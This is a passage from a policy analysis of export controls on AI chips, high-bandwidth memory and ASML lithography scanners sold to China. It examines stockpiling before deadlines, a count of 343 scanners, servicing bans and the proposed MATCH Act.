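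The companies clearly wanted more chips. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. But Beijing worried about depending on American technology and wanted firms to run their AI models on Chinese processors.

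The H200 is a poor guide to what would happen with components. Beijing has a reason to keep out the H200 because it competes with Huawei's Ascend, but it has strong reason to let in HBM, which goes into the Ascend. The critics' assumption is therefore more likely to hold for memory and chipmaking machines than for finished chips.

### The cases compared

| Case | For the stockpiling argument | Against it |
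|---|---|---|
| YMTC, from 2019 | Fear of controls can change a firm's plans years ahead | Nobody had announced a control on YMTC, which replaced suppliers instead of stockpiling |
| A800 and H800, 2022–23 | Officials knew of the gap for about ten months before they closed it | Buyers needed no warning, and much of the demand may have been ordinary |
| H20, 2025 | An immediate licence requirement kept deliveries well below orders | Firms tried to buy a year's supply without any formal notice |
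| TSMC-made dies | Huawei could legally buy the memory it needed to use them | Huawei broke existing rules to get the dies, so a shorter window would not have helped |
| H200, 2026 | About 600,000 chips reached Hong Kong within months | Beijing kept most of them off the mainland although US rules allowed the sales |

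## Stockpiled chipmaking machines and rules that leave less time to buy

A lithography scanner works for many years, printing the silicon wafers that factories cut into chips. One that arrives just before a deadline therefore adds capacity that lasts long after a stockpile of memory chips would have run out.

In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) give figures that indicate how much one chipmaking machine can produce. A scanner from ASML's NXT:1980 series could make about 2.4 million passes over wafers in a year if it never stopped. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so finest layers need two to four exposures each. That comes to roughly 100 passes per wafer, so one scanner could do all the printing for 24,000 wafers a year. Stops for repairs lower that figure, but factories can raise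 it by printing the coarser layers on simpler machines.

Chipmaking machines are harder to buy quickly than memory. Samsung had unsold HBM that it could ship immediately, whereas ASML shipped only 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. A scanner is also of little use without enough of the other machines that process each layer.

### Buying before the Dutch rules

The October 2022 US rules left ASML free to sell immersion scanners to China. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement on lithography, which SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* described as still verbal and extremely limited. In June 2023 the Dutch government published its rule, which required export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer models. That November the economist Sander Tordoir attributed a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to purchases of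 ASML machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up" (press quote in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, 2023).

The older NXT:1980i stayed on sale for longer. The US rule of October 2023 covered it, according to the South China Morning Post's *How latest US chip export controls exposed China’s weak link*. But Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* reported that ASML said the new limits applied only to "a limited number of advanced production facilities". The Netherlands began to require licences for the model on 7 September 2024, almost eleven months after the US rule. SemiAnalysis has complained that Japanese and Dutch rules come six months after American ones or not at all.

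Chinese firms used the time before controls took effect to stockpile chipmaking tools. SMIC reportedly bought enough lithography equipment before the Dutch controls to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month. Two lesser-known companies, SiEn and Pensun, reportedly took a "buy everything you can" approach, and their tools later moved to SMIC. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, puts China's purchases of chipmaking tools from the United States and its allies at $38 billion in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of that increase was ordinary expansion, since China was building many factories for older chips.

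### The count of 343 scanners

In October 2026 several news sites reported that China had stockpiled 343 immersion DUV scanners. The figure comes from an analysis by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants governments to ban all sales of these scanners to China. Tom's Hardware published it on 5 October (Shilov, 2026, *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*), and WinFuture repeated it the next day (*Großeinkauf*, 2026).

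CTS counted the scanners that suppliers had delivered since 2012, not the scanners in use. Nobody outside the factories seems to know how many are running, idle or worn out.

| Model | Delivered to China since 2012 | Dutch licence required since |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 | September 2024 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | 2023 |
| NXT:2000i | 6 | 2023 |
| Other models, by subtraction | 45 | — |

The three named models add up to 298, although WinFuture gives 296. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), refers to an estimated 350 scanners "in operation", but a count of deliveries can't show how many scanners are operating. An earlier count in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) puts China's imports at about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, which is compatible with the roughly 254 that the CTS figures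 imply for 2012 to 2024.

More than half of the 343 arrived in the last two years of the count. CTS estimates that Chinese firms bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion in total. WinFuture cautions that these numbers can't be confirmed from ASML's published accounts. Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate about 90 immersion scanners for 2024, by applying China's 70% share of ASML's DUV sales to the 129 that ASML shipped.

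The 2025 figure doesn't fit the stockpiling argument well. If CTS is right, ASML delivered about as many of these scanners in 2025, the first full year of licensing, as in the year before. Advance notice can't explain the 2025 deliveries, because the Dutch licence requirement was already in force. The Dutch government was still approving sales to Chinese firms that said they made older chips, a practice that the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) criticised in testimony to Congress.

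### Why SMIC could not use all its scanners

CSIS found that chipmaking tools other than lithography limited SMIC's output. Production figures support this. Fedasiuk and Torres cite a Huawei target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026. Even if each wafer yielded only 20 working dies, a deliberately low assumption, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers for the year, fewer than SMIC's scanners could reportedly print in a month. SMIC also makes phone chips and has other customers, but that can't account for so large a gap.

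The early purchases of scanners therefore did less for Chinese AI chip production in the short run than one would expect from the number bought, but they may matter more later. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) describes Chinese toolmakers as well advanced in etching and deposition but far behind in lithography. If SMIC can fill its gaps with Chinese etching and deposition tools, a shortage of those tools will no longer limit its use of the stockpiled scanners.

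Chinese scanners will take longer to produce in large numbers. A state-backed company in Shanghai plans to build about five immersion scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS expect large-scale production within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, while Low and colleagues use the mid-2030s as their starting point. The later date would make the machines China already owns much more valuable.

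### Making controls bind sooner

BIS can stop a seller immediately. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that sales of the A100 and H100 to China needed a licence, more than a month before the October rules. The rule published in October 2023 would have let Nvidia keep shipping until mid-November, but within a week the government told the company that the limits on its data-centre chips already applied. The H20 restriction of April 2025 took effect immediately and kept Chinese firms from receiving much of what they had ordered.

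Is-informed letters suit products with few sellers, such as HBM, which has three large ones. BIS would probably have needed its new foreign direct product rule to bind the two Korean companies, but it could have made that rule binding on publication. A letter can leave a seller with goods it can no longer sell, as happened to Nvidia with its H20s. It also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can keep selling a similar product until BIS sends it a letter too or publishes a general rule.

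Letters from Washington would have done little to stop ASML's scanner sales while Dutch rules allowed them. A common start date for US and allied controls would have done more. If the Netherlands had required licences for the NXT:1980i from October 2023, ASML would have had almost eleven fewer months to sell it without one. At the 2024 rate, that period represents about 80 scanners, though the 2025 deliveries suggest that the Dutch government would have approved many of them anyway.

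Governments need time to negotiate a common start date for export controls, and the talks let more people learn of the plan. The United States can avoid the wait by extending the foreign direct product rule to ASML's machines, which use light sources from Cymer, a company in California. Fedasiuk and Torres recommend this only if diplomacy fails, because allies might see it as American overreach. A government that already requires export licences can also stop sales without writing a new rule, as the Dutch government did when it revoked ASML's licence to ship certain NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners.

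More staff and money would help BIS close gaps sooner after finding them. The H800 episode suggests the gain would be limited, since officials were slow to act on a problem they already knew about. Negotiation between agencies may have delayed them more than understaffing did. Extra investigators would probably be more useful for tracing companies like SiEn and Pensun, whose purchases ended up with a buyer the controls were meant to stop.

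### Covering more goods and more buyers

When one product is restricted, buyers can guess what may be restricted next. After BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, CXMT reportedly began buying machines for making HBM months before HBM itself was restricted. If BIS had restricted both HBM and the relevant machines in 2022, Huawei could have stockpiled less foreign memory, and CXMT would have had a harder time replacing it.

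However, broader rules take longer to write. They affect more companies, each with a reason to lobby and to warn its customers. BIS could reduce this problem by controlling the main product and its closest substitutes first and leaving rarer cases for later, but this risks creating new loopholes.

Country-wide controls on machines would deal with the SiEn and Pensun problem, because it would no longer matter which Chinese company placed the order. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP recommends them for all equipment that handles 300-millimetre wafers, the standard size for modern chips, and for other machines that China cannot easily replace. Fedasiuk and Torres propose a narrower version, with thresholds for technical features such as how precisely a scanner aligns one layer with the next, and a presumption of denial for any machine above them, whatever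 the buyer says it will make. BIS would no longer have to prove that an exporter knew about a misuse.

A country-wide ban would cost much more than an earlier compliance date. ASML's total sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue, and many of its scanners there make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. China might also retaliate. Because a country-wide ban restricts more trade, someone can accept the critics' complaint about timing without supporting the ban.

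### Servicing and parts

Limits on servicing can still affect machines that are already in China, while most other remedies come too late. According to Fedasiuk and Torres, scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* explains that current rules let ASML do basic maintenance but not upgrades that would significantly improve performance. CNAS expects that ending maintenance would degrade the fleet within a year. It also argues that China has few top lithography engineers and would have to choose between having them repair old scanners and having them develop new ones.

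If CNAS is right, a servicing ban would undo part of what buyers gained from the Dutch delays. But phasing it in or announcing it early would weaken it, because factories could stockpile spare parts. The Netherlands may also be unable to prevent this. Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, said in Tom's Hardware's *ASML under fire for selling DUV equipment to Chinese firm* that the Dutch government had no control over exports of parts.

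@lithos_graphein, who reports 30 years in the industry, thinks a servicing ban would backfire. ASML's service contracts give it control over the scanners' parts and over data that even the factories running them can't see. If ASML left, Chinese toolmakers could take the machines apart and use the data to learn how ASML improves its designs. The harm would be serious and irreversible, but its likelihood is uncertain. The argument is more persuasive about the data than about the hardware, because the scanners are already in Chinese factories. The same article also says there are no shortcuts in lithography, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fleet of used machines would provide one.

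A partial ban on servicing might keep some of the benefit with less risk. ASML could keep servicing scanners in factories that make only older chips and stop servicing them in factories that make advanced ones. But this brings back the problem of facility-by-facility rules, since SMIC could move parts or whole machines between sites.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS's rule on remote access to chips became binding on new shipments three days after its release, which left buyers much less time to stockpile than the 29 days BIS allowed for HBM. The August leak gave a much earlier warning, but it revealed only part of the plan, so buyers in countries it did not name had less reason to hurry.

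The rule also requires a licence for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, even if their chips arrived years ago. A company that rushed to fill a data centre in October may therefore be unable to keep serving its Chinese customers. This makes buying early riskier, much as a servicing ban would for scanners.

The 90-day transition for existing data centres carries a smaller risk than it would for goods, because a Chinese AI company can't store computing time for later use. It can still train a model sooner than planned and keep it after access ends. The benefit is that data centres get time to apply for licences and their other customers avoid a sudden interruption.

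### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which a bipartisan group in Congress introduced in April 2026, would apply several of these remedies to chipmaking machines. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would have to impose stricter controls on its own. According to @lithos_graphein, the act had become part of the Senate's annual defence bill by 23 November but was not yet law. The Senate version would also cut off servicing, though that provision might not survive negotiations with the House.

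The 150-day deadline addresses the complaint that allies follow "six months or never" by replacing an open-ended delay with a fixed one. But buyers also know how long they have, and 150 days is almost exactly the length of the notice window for HBM in 2024. They have also known about the bill since April. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 and the count began that day, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, more than a year after the bill was introduced.

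How much China could buy in 150 days depends on ASML's output and Dutch licences. At the 2025 rate, China would get about 37 more NXT:1980i scanners, roughly a tenth of the CTS count. Even if ASML sent China every immersion scanner it made, China would get only about 53 at the 2024 production rate. The Dutch government could reduce either number by refusing licences while it negotiated.

ASML's sales show no rush by Chinese customers so far. China's share of its system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, according to TNW's *ASML shares fell 6.5%*. This is weak evidence because the bill was introduced in the first month of the second quarter, and customers order scanners well before ASML delivers them. Orders for parts would be a better sign that customers are preparing for a servicing ban.

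Fedasiuk and Torres, who support the bill's aims, expect deep friction with the Netherlands over ASML's lost revenue and any attempt to impose US rules on Dutch-made machines. The Dutch government now decides which Chinese factories may buy an NXT:1980i, and the act would in effect give that decision to the US government. Congress could leave less time to buy by freezing sales during the 150 days, but the Dutch government would then bear most of the cost before it had agreed to anything.
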